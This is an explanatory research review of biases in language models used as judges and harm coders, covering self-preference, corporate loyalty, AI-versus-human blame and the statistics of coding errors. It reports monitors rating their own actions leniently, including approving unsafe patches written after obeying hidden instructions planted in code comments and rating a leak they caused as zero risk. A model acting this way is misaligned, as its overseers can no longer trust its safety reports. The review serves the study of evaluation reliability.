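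On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%. That was 20.0 percentage points higher than its average for other models' wrong answers, which must have been about 34.1%. About 34 of the 54 points were therefore ordinary bad judging, and 20 were specific to its own answers, whereas older methods would have counted all 54 as bias. This estimate rests on only 20 questions, since a strong model makes few mistakes.

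Other combinations of model and task gave quite different results:

| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for others' wrong answers | Difference (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

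The last row comes from a repeat of the 2024 experiment, the best-known example of self-preference. In the repeat, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for their own inferior ones, which is the opposite of self-preference on this measure.

Roytburg and colleagues describe their summary figure of 89.6% inconsistently. In the abstract it seems to be the share of self-preference that survives the control, but in the introduction it is the share that the judges' uncertainty explains. The results table supports the introduction. It covers 54 combinations of model and dataset, and excluding the four for news summaries, measured self-preference falls by an average of 89.6% with the control.

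This average gives a test with 20 questions the same weight as one with more than 2,000, and it includes falls of over 100%, where the difference turned negative. The share of apparent bias that remains varies, so a model may keep more or less than a tenth. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the difference stayed significantly above zero, averaging about 10 points. Larger models tended to keep more of their apparent bias, which is a little discouraging because organisations would rather use stronger models as coders. Having the judge reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce the bias, and it often made the Qwen models more biased.

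The control matches answers only on whether they lost to the competitor's, so it doesn't account for the fact that one wrong answer can be much more convincing than another. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with only the wrong answers that matched the judge's own wrong answer, and got similar but less precise results. For open-ended tasks such as summaries, other models decided which answer was better, so those results are less certain than the ones for mathematics and code.

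### Self-preference in current models

Most of the models in that study are now old. Ansari and colleagues tested much newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and controlled for answer quality differently, by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. If seven outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2 places.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Four of them show how much the choice of measure matters:

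| Judge | Competing answers ranked below its own | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Qwen 3.8 27B seldom ranked its own answers above others, but it still ranked them slightly higher than the outside judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the outside judges did but ranked them more than two places higher than the judges did, probably because it scores all answers strictly. This complicates harm coding because model coders usually give scores rather than rankings, and a strict coder can favour its own output without its scores looking generous.

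The judges also ranked simulated consultations, in which each model played a doctor talking to a patient. The bias was about half as large here, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the least biased, at 0.42 and 0.29 places on average.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nine tenths of self-preference is an illusion, but the two studies control for different things. Suppose a model wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy. It will recommend the drug and, as a judge, approve the recommendation whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues would subtract much of that effect, because the judge would also vote for another model's answer with the same mistake. Ansari and colleagues would count it as self-preference. Their medical review of the answers was unfinished, so they can't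 say whether the models or the outside judges were more accurate.

The distinction matters less for counting harms accurately than for finding out whether models recognise their own output. A chatbot whose standards allow agreeing with a delusional user will probably write such replies and then code them as harmless. The count will be too low even if the model doesn't favour its own output.

Part of the effect seems to come from familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, without showing any judge its own answers. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. On average, each word or word fragment was also about twice as predictable to a judge in answers from its own family as in answers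 from other families. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. The paper notes that this is a statistical association and doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Their paper also shows that differences in answer quality can easily distort a measure of bias. A common method compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families. By this method, Qwen looked heavily biased (16.0 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4), because Qwen wrote better answers than Yi. After correction for answer quality, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

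### Rating an action from earlier in the conversation

A model coder can also meet its own output as something it did a moment ago. A programming assistant may write a change to some software (a patch) and then have to say whether the patch is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this situation with 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared:

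- In a fresh context, the user's message contained the patch and asked for a rating.
- In the previous-turn version, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely they were to be correct. Automated tests determined which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which makes failures harder for a monitor to catch.

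In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions to write unsafe code in the comments of software files, for example to build a database query in a way that attackers can exploit. They kept only the cases where the model followed the hidden instruction, then asked it whether to approve the patch. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work.

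Some individual changes were extreme. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Large increases in the risk rating were five to ten times less common than large decreases. Giving a model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had very little effect by comparison. When the patch stayed in the user's message and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues suspect that the bias arises because developers train models to act as consistent agents, so a model that has just produced a patch tends to give it a rating consistent with having produced it. On this account, telling a model that it wrote the patch has less effect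 because the patch is still presented as something a user submitted for review. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish the mechanism, and the researchers call for more work on it.

The bias also depends on the model having actually written the text. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn and same-turn versions, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Tests on fixed examples can therefore miss the problem. A developer testing a monitor will usually collect actions from people or other models and insert them into the conversation as if the monitor had taken them. The monitor will score very well on this test, but its accuracy will drop in use, when it rates its own actions.

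Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, and they acknowledge that the effect could differ in long tasks with many steps. In some simulated computer tasks, models also judged actions more leniently when the conversation attributed those actions to them, even though they hadn't taken them.

### When only a label identifies the author

In a later experiment, Chae, Kim and colleagues found a clearer effect from stated authorship (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). To prevent models from favoring a familiar writing style, they gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles, and asked each model to select the 20 that would make the best story. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7.

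Without labels, self-preference vanished once the researchers allowed for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge. They had to leave out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, but a different analysis that kept all ten also found no significant self-preference. Each model's tastes were fairly distinctive, and a simple program could identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing. The judges therefore had a pattern to recognise in their own selections, but it didn't lead to higher scores. Together with the result on familiar wording, this suggests that self-preference depends heavily on the model's own prose being present.

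Chae and colleagues described a selection to the judges as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and sometimes the description was false. The "own" label raised scores on the four qualities by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the "other" label. All ten judges gave higher scores on average under the "own" label, and it made no difference who had actually made the selection.

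The effects that Chae and colleagues and Khullar and colleagues found are similar in size. Chae and colleagues found an average shift of about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is about 7% of the range, and Khullar and colleagues found differences of up to half a point out of ten, or up to 5%. The results differ more in consistency, because telling a model that it had written the code didn't reliably raise its ratings in the coding experiments. Judgments of stories are also more open to suggestion than judgments of whether a patch is safe. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell by 0.09 places. They used the models' names, whereas Chae and colleagues used "your own", and a model may not connect its commercial name with itself as readily.

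### Checks in safety benchmarks

Few of these experiments covered harm to people. Two safety benchmarks did, and both tested for favouritism because their judges rated models from their own families.

In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children, such as a request for help in gaining a child's trust or a message from a teenager who has become attached to a chatbot. Three of the chatbots tested, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also judged whether each response was acceptable. The researchers first compared the failure rates from each judge separately and saw no strong sign that judges favoured chatbots from their own model families.

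A more careful analysis of the same benchmark did find some leniency. It used 7,489 individual judgements and adjusted for each judge's strictness and each chatbot's quality. The coefficient for a judge and chatbot from the same family was −0.350, so the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower (e^−0.350 ≈ 0.70). If judges from other families rejected 30% of a chatbot's responses, a judge from its own family would reject about 23%. The analysis covered only five chatbots, three of which were the judges, so "same family" in practice meant the same model.

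The reported p-value (2 × 10⁻⁹) probably overstates the certainty, because each response appears in the data up to three times, once for each judge. The effect is still in the same direction as in the medical study, and its size is modest. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that allowing for it hardly changed the ranking of the chatbots. That is reassuring for comparisons between chatbots, but a published rate of harm could be wrong even if the ranking is right.

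In MHSafeEval, Lee and colleagues looked for favouritism by measuring agreement between their OpenAI and Google judges. Agreement was 60.3% on replies written by GPT-3.5 and 61.9% on those written by Gemini. The researchers reasoned that favouritism would have made agreement higher on GPT-3.5's replies, and concluded that there was none.

This reasoning doesn't really work. If the OpenAI judge excused GPT-3.5's harmful replies and the Google judge didn't, they would agree less often on those replies. Agreement also doesn't show which judge was more lenient. A better check would compare how often each judge called each family's replies harmful. The two judges also agreed only about as often as two coin tosses would on five of the eight chatbots, so a bias as large as the one found in CAREBench could easily have gone undetected. MHSafeEval therefore gives little evidence either way.

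### Transcripts and news reports

Most of these findings are relevant when a model codes transcripts of its own conversations or those of a closely related model. CAREBench is the nearest comparison for harm coding, because its judges assessed each response separately instead of ranking it against others. Its 30% reduction in odds shouldn't be used to correct Anthropic's rates, because the models and the question were different. But it suggests that some leniency is more likely than none, and that an outside model or a human should code a sample of the same transcripts.

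Self-attribution bias depends on how the coder receives the transcript. If a company asks a chatbot at the end of a conversation whether the chatbot's advice was harmful, the advice appears in the chatbot's own earlier turns. The experiments with code suggest that the chatbot will often underrate the harm in this case. Pasting the finished conversation into a new request should remove most of this effect, though the coder might still favor familiar wording. Whichever format a company uses, it should test the coder on the coder's own conversations, because a test on conversations with another company's chatbot could make the coder look more accurate than it is.

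News reports mostly don't contain the model's own wording, so a preference for familiar prose can have little effect on how the model codes them. The model coding a report also didn't take the reported action earlier in the same conversation. So the strongest effects in these studies probably don't apply to the harm codes in the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor.

The problems with self-rating could return when a model checks its own harm ratings. Suppose a model rates a voice-cloning scam as "minor" and the next message asks whether that rating is right. The model is now judging its own earlier action, as it does when it reviews a patch it wrote, and it may fail to correct a wrong rating for the same reason it can miss a fault in the patch. This applies equally to ratings of transcripts and news reports, and checking the rating in a separate context should largely avoid it.

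News reports also often name the system involved, so Claude may be classifying a story about Claude. The name could affect the rating as the labels did in the story experiment, or it could have almost no effect, as in the medical one. None of these studies changed the name of the responsible model in a report of harm and asked for a severity rating, so the size of any effect is unknown. An effect as large as the shift that Chae and colleagues found would be about 0.3 of a level on a five-level scale, roughly the same as lowering three in ten ratings by one level.

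## Whether models judge AI-caused harm more leniently than human-caused harm

When a Claude model classifies the harm in a news story about Claude, three biases could affect the result. The model could favour text it wrote, the self-preference covered in the previous section. It could treat harm by any AI system as less serious than the same harm by a person. Or it could judge Anthropic more leniently because Anthropic made it. The last two matter most for news reports, which rarely contain the model's own wording. The model could also be harsher on AI than on people, or harsher on its own developer than on others.

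Incident databases can't show whether models are biased about AI in general, because every entry involves AI and there are no human-caused harms for comparison. Testing for this bias requires experiments that keep the event the same and vary whether an AI or a human caused it. Most such experiments measure blame, trust or tone, and none tests severity coding.

### Crashes with and without a human driver

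The closest experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Between July and November 2023, Chu, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge traffic accidents (*Road Rage Against the Machine*, 2026). Some chats described a crash caused by a human driver, and others described the same crash caused by an automated driving system. The researchers treated each new chat as a separate participant and compared the models' average ratings with people's.

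| Crash and judge | Blame for machine (1–10) | Blame for human driver (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash from an earlier study, Chinese participants | 7.92 | 7.42 |
| Same crash, GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 |
| Newly written crash, Chinese participants | 6.73 | 5.24 |
| Same crash, GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 |
| Same crash, GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 |

GPT-4 blamed the machine more than the human in both crashes, as people did. GPT-3.5 showed a significant difference only in the second, so the usual summary, that GPT-4 had the bias and GPT-3.5 didn't, is slightly oversimplified. Chu and colleagues wrote the second crash scenario themselves so that the models couldn't have seen people's answers to it in training. In that scenario, GPT-4's gap was 2.9 points, about twice the gap among people.

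The comparison is flawed, however, because the question in the machine version was how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", while in the human version it was only about the driver. Some of the extra blame may have been meant for the manufacturer.

Another experiment avoided this by asking about the car alone, using four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful than the human driver's by 0.08, and GPT-3.5 by 0.07. GPT-4 also rated the car's action as less morally right but less intentional, and in two of the four accidents it rated the car as less responsible than the human driver. In their explanations, the models often wrote that a car follows its programming and has no intentions.

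Of these ratings, harm is the closest to severity. Because the outcomes were identical, a coder rating only the outcome would have shown no gap. The machine was rated worse by 0.08, equivalent to about a third of a level on a five-level severity scale. These two models' results therefore don't support the worry that models judge other machines leniently, at least in cases involving cars.

### Whether newer models do the same

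No one seems to have published a replication of the crash experiments with models from 2025 or 2026, and the result may well no longer hold. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models how much they would trust a human expert or an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. In mid-2024 all eight models trusted the human more, by an average of 5 to 31 points out of 100. In January 2026 the researchers repeated the test with six newer models. The average gap was close to zero, and the only model with a significant gap, GPT-5, trusted the algorithm more. The tests measured trust rather than blame, but they found that a general attitude towards machines had disappeared or reversed in about 18 months.

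The 2024 models also contradicted themselves. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, then asked them to bet on one of the two. Most of the models tended to bet on the algorithm, often even when the expert had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%. Asking a model what it thinks of AI is therefore a poor way to predict how it will classify an incident.

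In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the stated author of a text. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which included no stated author, "a person", people of three nationalities, and an LLM. This produced 192,000 assessments.

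The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news article about the study, reports that the models trusted humans more than other AIs. This is true of three of the four models, but the effect was tiny. Compared with no stated author, attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2. For o3-mini, it raised agreement by 0.60 points, almost as much as attributing it to "a person" did (0.67). Agreeing with an opinion is also very different from judging harm.

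Nationality had a much larger effect. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. If incident coding has a similar bias, the name of a company or country in a report could affect the classification more than whether the actor was an AI.

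Models routinely assess other AI systems, but these assessments seldom include a human for comparison. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for example, four frontier models rate the severity of AI agents' misconduct from 0 to 5. All 12 systems tested were language models, so the scores can't show whether the judges would have rated the same misconduct by a human employee more harshly.

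*Audit Without Verification* (2026) asked models to identify which agent in a chain of AI agents had introduced a fault. When the fault was a missing document, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95% of episodes, wherever the fault had entered. The paper tested whether the model was protecting itself and rejected that explanation. Uneven blame can therefore come from a habit of giving the same answer rather than from favouritism, and a test for leniency has to distinguish the two.

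### Stories about the model's own developer

More recent evidence on named developers does show leniency in some models. In a preregistered experiment, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was to the company concerned.

The analysis accounts for some companies having worse scandals than others and some models giving more favourable answers about every company. It counts Claude as partial only if its answers about Anthropic are more favourable than one would expect from its answers about other companies and from other models' answers about the same Anthropic stories. A partiality of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest.

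| Developer | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically significant, but the last three are not. Anthropic's result equals about a fifth of a point on the judges' 1-to-5 scale, and xAI's about three fifths. At all four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that this could reflect real progress, coincidence, or newer models recognising that they are being tested.

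These figures measure the tone of a discussion. Many of the questions invited an opinion, such as whether the user should change how they deal with the company, and a codebook with defined severity levels would leave less room for spin. However, in at least 23 answers about stories that broke after their training data ended, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 treated the exchange as a possible test, in one case of whether Claude would believe fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. An incident monitor also constantly gives a model news from after its training data ended. If the model treats such stories as doubtful more often when they concern its own developer, it may code the harm as unconfirmed or leave it out.

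*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design, changing only the company's name. In one task, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The two studies agree about Anthropic but not about OpenAI, perhaps because *Value Leakage* mostly measured estimates and advice, while the other study measured tone.

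In another task, which was closer to coding, an AI agent had to choose the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to four different models. An unbiased agent would have picked each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, picked the answer attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one attributed to GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on everyday questions but not on the proofs.

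None of the agents' messages to the user mentioned the labels. This matters for records such as the MIT tracker, which stores a written justification for each code, because a justification can look sensible and still omit what changed the decision. The bias disappeared in both agents when Betley and colleagues told them to load only the questions and answers. A vaguer instruction to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

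### How people divide the blame

Researchers usually check a language model's classifications against people's, but people's judgements also depend on whether the actor is an AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

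It is tempting to read this as a bias against AI, but the two did different things. The AI chose the crime, and the user only asked for money. Later experiments swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare blame for the same act:

| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the other to make money, without mentioning hacking | 50 | 26 |
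| Chose to hack accounts when asked only to make money | 94 | 74 |
| Told the other to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts on instruction | 87 | 47 |

The AI received less blame in every row. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous. The driverless-car experiments found the opposite. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) also found harsher judgments of machines. Its participants considered eight of the eleven possible ways to split money between two parties less appropriate when a language model had chosen them than when a human had. People judge machines more harshly than humans in some situations and more leniently in others, so there is no single human tendency for a model to copy or for researchers to correct.

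Validating a model against expert coders can miss a bias that the coders share. Suppose the coders rate a harm a third of a level more severe when an AI caused it. A model that matched them perfectly would have a kappa of 1 and the same bias, while a model that ignored the cause and rated only the harm would have a lower kappa. Neither kappa would reveal the bias, because all the test cases involve AI.

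Chu and colleagues mention several possible justifications for judging AI more harshly, such as reasonable scepticism about a new technology or a higher standard for machines that should outperform humans. These are decent arguments about blame but much weaker ones about severity, since a pedestrian's broken leg is no worse because software was steering. A codebook can let coders consider the actor when they judge blame and still require them to ignore the actor when they rate the injury.

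The options people are given also affect whom they blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in invented cases, such as a voice-cloning scam and an AI agent that deleted a company's data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI.

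Three jurors who began with the same division show what could happen next:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, first juror | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The third moved so much to the victim and the user that the deployer ended up with less than before. Of the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% shifted some fault to the victim or the user if the neutral outcome is for the deployer to inherit the AI's share, and 27% did if it is proportional scaling.

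Nguyen and colleagues studied people, and models might behave differently. Codebooks also differ in whether they let a coder name "AI" as the responsible entity. The MIT scheme does, but a coder whose codebook lists only people and organisations has to choose one of those instead. A database coded without the "AI" option could show more user error than one coded with it, even if both covered the same incidents and neither coder was biased.

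### A matched-report test

A direct test of leniency would have a model classify several versions of the same report that differ only in who acted. Research on gender provides a good template. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each dispute in four versions, covering every combination of male and female for the storyteller and the other person. Four models then judged whether the storyteller was at fault.

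Changing a person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of the verdicts, depending on the model. That rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because verdicts also vary when the input stays the same. When GPT-5 mini judged the same version five times, its verdicts matched its own majority verdict only 90% to 93% of the time. But random changes should favour men and women about equally, and between 64% and 73% of the changes favoured women, which is stronger evidence of bias.

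The study also measured the effects of the storyteller's gender and the other person's gender separately. Making the storyteller a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. A study that changed only the storyteller's gender would have missed most of the bias. Tests that change the actor in an incident report must therefore describe the victim in exactly the same words, and a separate test should vary the victim's description.

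Applied to incident reports, the test would go like this:

1. Write or adapt a report that states all the facts relevant to severity, including the injuries, the losses and the number of people affected.
2. Make versions in which the actor is a person, an unnamed AI system, or the AI of a named company.
3. Have people check that each version reads naturally and that nothing else has changed.
4. Give every version to the coder in a separate context, several times, and average its ratings.
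5. Subtract the rating of one version from the rating of another for each report, and average the differences.

If aᵢ is the severity rating of report i with an AI as the actor and hᵢ is the rating with a person, the average difference over n reports is

D = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)

A negative D means that the coder is more lenient towards AI. Here are some invented ratings by a Claude model on a scale from 1 to 5:

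| Report | Person | Unnamed AI | OpenAI's AI | Anthropic's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of medicine advised | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit payments stopped in error | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Medical records sent to a stranger | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Customer insulted | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Savings transferred to a fraudster | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Mean** | **3.0** | **2.6** | **3.0** | **2.2** |

The differences between the unnamed AI and the person are −1, 0, −1, +1 and −1, so D = −0.4. The coder looks lenient towards AI, but the standard error is also 0.4, and five reports are too few to distinguish this from chance. With 500 reports and the same spread of differences, the standard error would be 0.04, and a D of −0.4 would be strong evidence of leniency.

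The coder rates the same harm 0.8 lower when the report names Anthropic as the AI's developer than when it names OpenAI. Some of this gap might reflect the two companies' reputations rather than loyalty. If a Google model coded the same reports and rated the Anthropic versions 0.3 lower, the remaining 0.5 would be specific to Claude. Finke and Casper used the same reasoning for news stories.

The test has some practical difficulties. A reader may reasonably assume that a faulty chatbot gave the same bad advice to thousands of other people, so if a report leaves out the number affected, the gap between ratings of the AI and human versions could reflect that assumption rather than bias. Some incidents have no natural human version. A model may also have memorized a famous case, so that changing the name has no effect on its rating, and it is therefore better to use invented or obscure events.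 Experts should rate the same versions to show whether the model's gap is larger or smaller than theirs.

No published study appears to have run this test on incident reports, so it is untested for the databases described earlier whether model coders are lenient towards AI systems in general or towards their own developers. The related experiments don't consistently show either leniency or harshness towards AI in general, but they do make it plausible that Claude and Grok are somewhat lenient towards their own developers.

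Researchers would need to test the whole pipeline as well as the severity rating. If the rating step receives only a list of harms, as in the MIT tracker's 2025 version, the list may not show whether an AI or a human caused them, but the step that produced the list could still have omitted a harm.

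## How coding errors change counts and trends

A lenient model coder would lower the count of harms, but one that isn't lenient can still get the count badly wrong. Most published figures are totals or shares, such as the number of incidents in a year or the share of conversations that were harmful. Errors cancel out in these figures only if the coder wrongly adds about as many cases as it misses, and for rare harms it usually adds far more than it misses.

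### Why a 99% accurate coder can triple a rare harm

Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful. A model coder has a recall of 90%, so it finds nine in ten of them. It also has a false-positive rate of 1%, which means that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, this happens:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
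| **Harmless** | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

The coder classifies 99% of the conversations correctly, but it reports a harm rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%. About two in three of its flags are false. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces more false flags than there are harmful conversations.

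The same coder would undercount a common harm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below f / (f + m), where f is the false-positive rate and m is the share of real cases the coder misses. For this coder, that threshold is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. A harm present in 30% of conversations would show up as 27.7%. It is 60 times as common as the 0.5% harm, but the raw figures would make it look only 19 times as common.

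If we know the coder's error rates, we can undo the distortion. Let θ be the true rate, r the recall and p the share of conversations the coder flags. The flags consist of real cases found and harmless cases wrongly included:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ(r − f), and so

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, θ = (0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005, which is the true 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models.

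The formula is exact, but the error rates that go into it are estimates. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless conversations and find that the coder flagged 10 of them. At 95% confidence, the real false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected harm rate would then range from below zero to 1.1%, so the check wouldn't establish that the harm exists. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled cases give a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points. That margin is narrow enough to be useful for a harm found in 30% of conversations, but too wide for one found in 0.5%, let alone in 0.076%, the rate Anthropic reported for severe potential to distort beliefs.

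There is another version of the correction that starts from the flagged cases:

true count = flagged count × precision / recall

Multiplying the number of flagged conversations by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of 1,445 × 0.311 / 0.90 ≈ 500 harmful conversations. This method is often the more practical one for rare harms, because people can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Recall is still hard to measure, because only about one in 2,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, and a reader could go through thousands and find one or two.

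### When the coding model changes

Suppose the company replaces its coding model with one that has the same recall but a false-positive rate of 2%. The new model flags 450 harmful conversations and 1,990 harmless ones, so the reported rate rises from 1.445% to 2.44%. That is a 69% increase with no change in users' conversations. The new model is still 98% accurate, so it might still pass a routine test.

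Correcting the new figure with the old error rates would increase the error. It gives (0.0244 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 1.6%, so harm would seem to have more than tripled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when a model judge compares two other models. Using one set of error rates for both saves work, but it is valid only if the judge assesses each model equally well. On a set of biology questions, the judge Mistral Large was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen 2.5 had written them than when Gemma 3 had. Recall minus the false-positive rate, which would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. In these tests, correcting the results with shared error rates could identify the wrong model as better, with high confidence. By the same logic, error rates from one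 chatbot's conversations, or from one year's incident reports, may not apply to another's.

Real models can differ by much more than one percentage point. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the tweets as hate speech on average, and GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%. An organisation that upgraded from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 could have reported that hate speech had fallen by about half when only the model had changed.

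The estimates also depended on how the researchers set up the task. They kept the definitions the same but varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, saw one tweet at a time or six, and had to state its confidence. Across all combinations of model and set-up, the estimate for hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Showing six tweets at a time raised the estimate for three models and lowered it for four, so no single adjustment would correct this effect for all of them.

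Repeating the same set-up revealed little of the variation between set-ups. Three runs of one model with one set-up agreed with a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.76 for different set-ups of the same model. The usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets would be about ±1.7 points, but it rose to ±17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues included the variation from models and set-ups. The models' stated confidence was little help, because it tracked how often they agreed with themselves better than how often they agreed with people.

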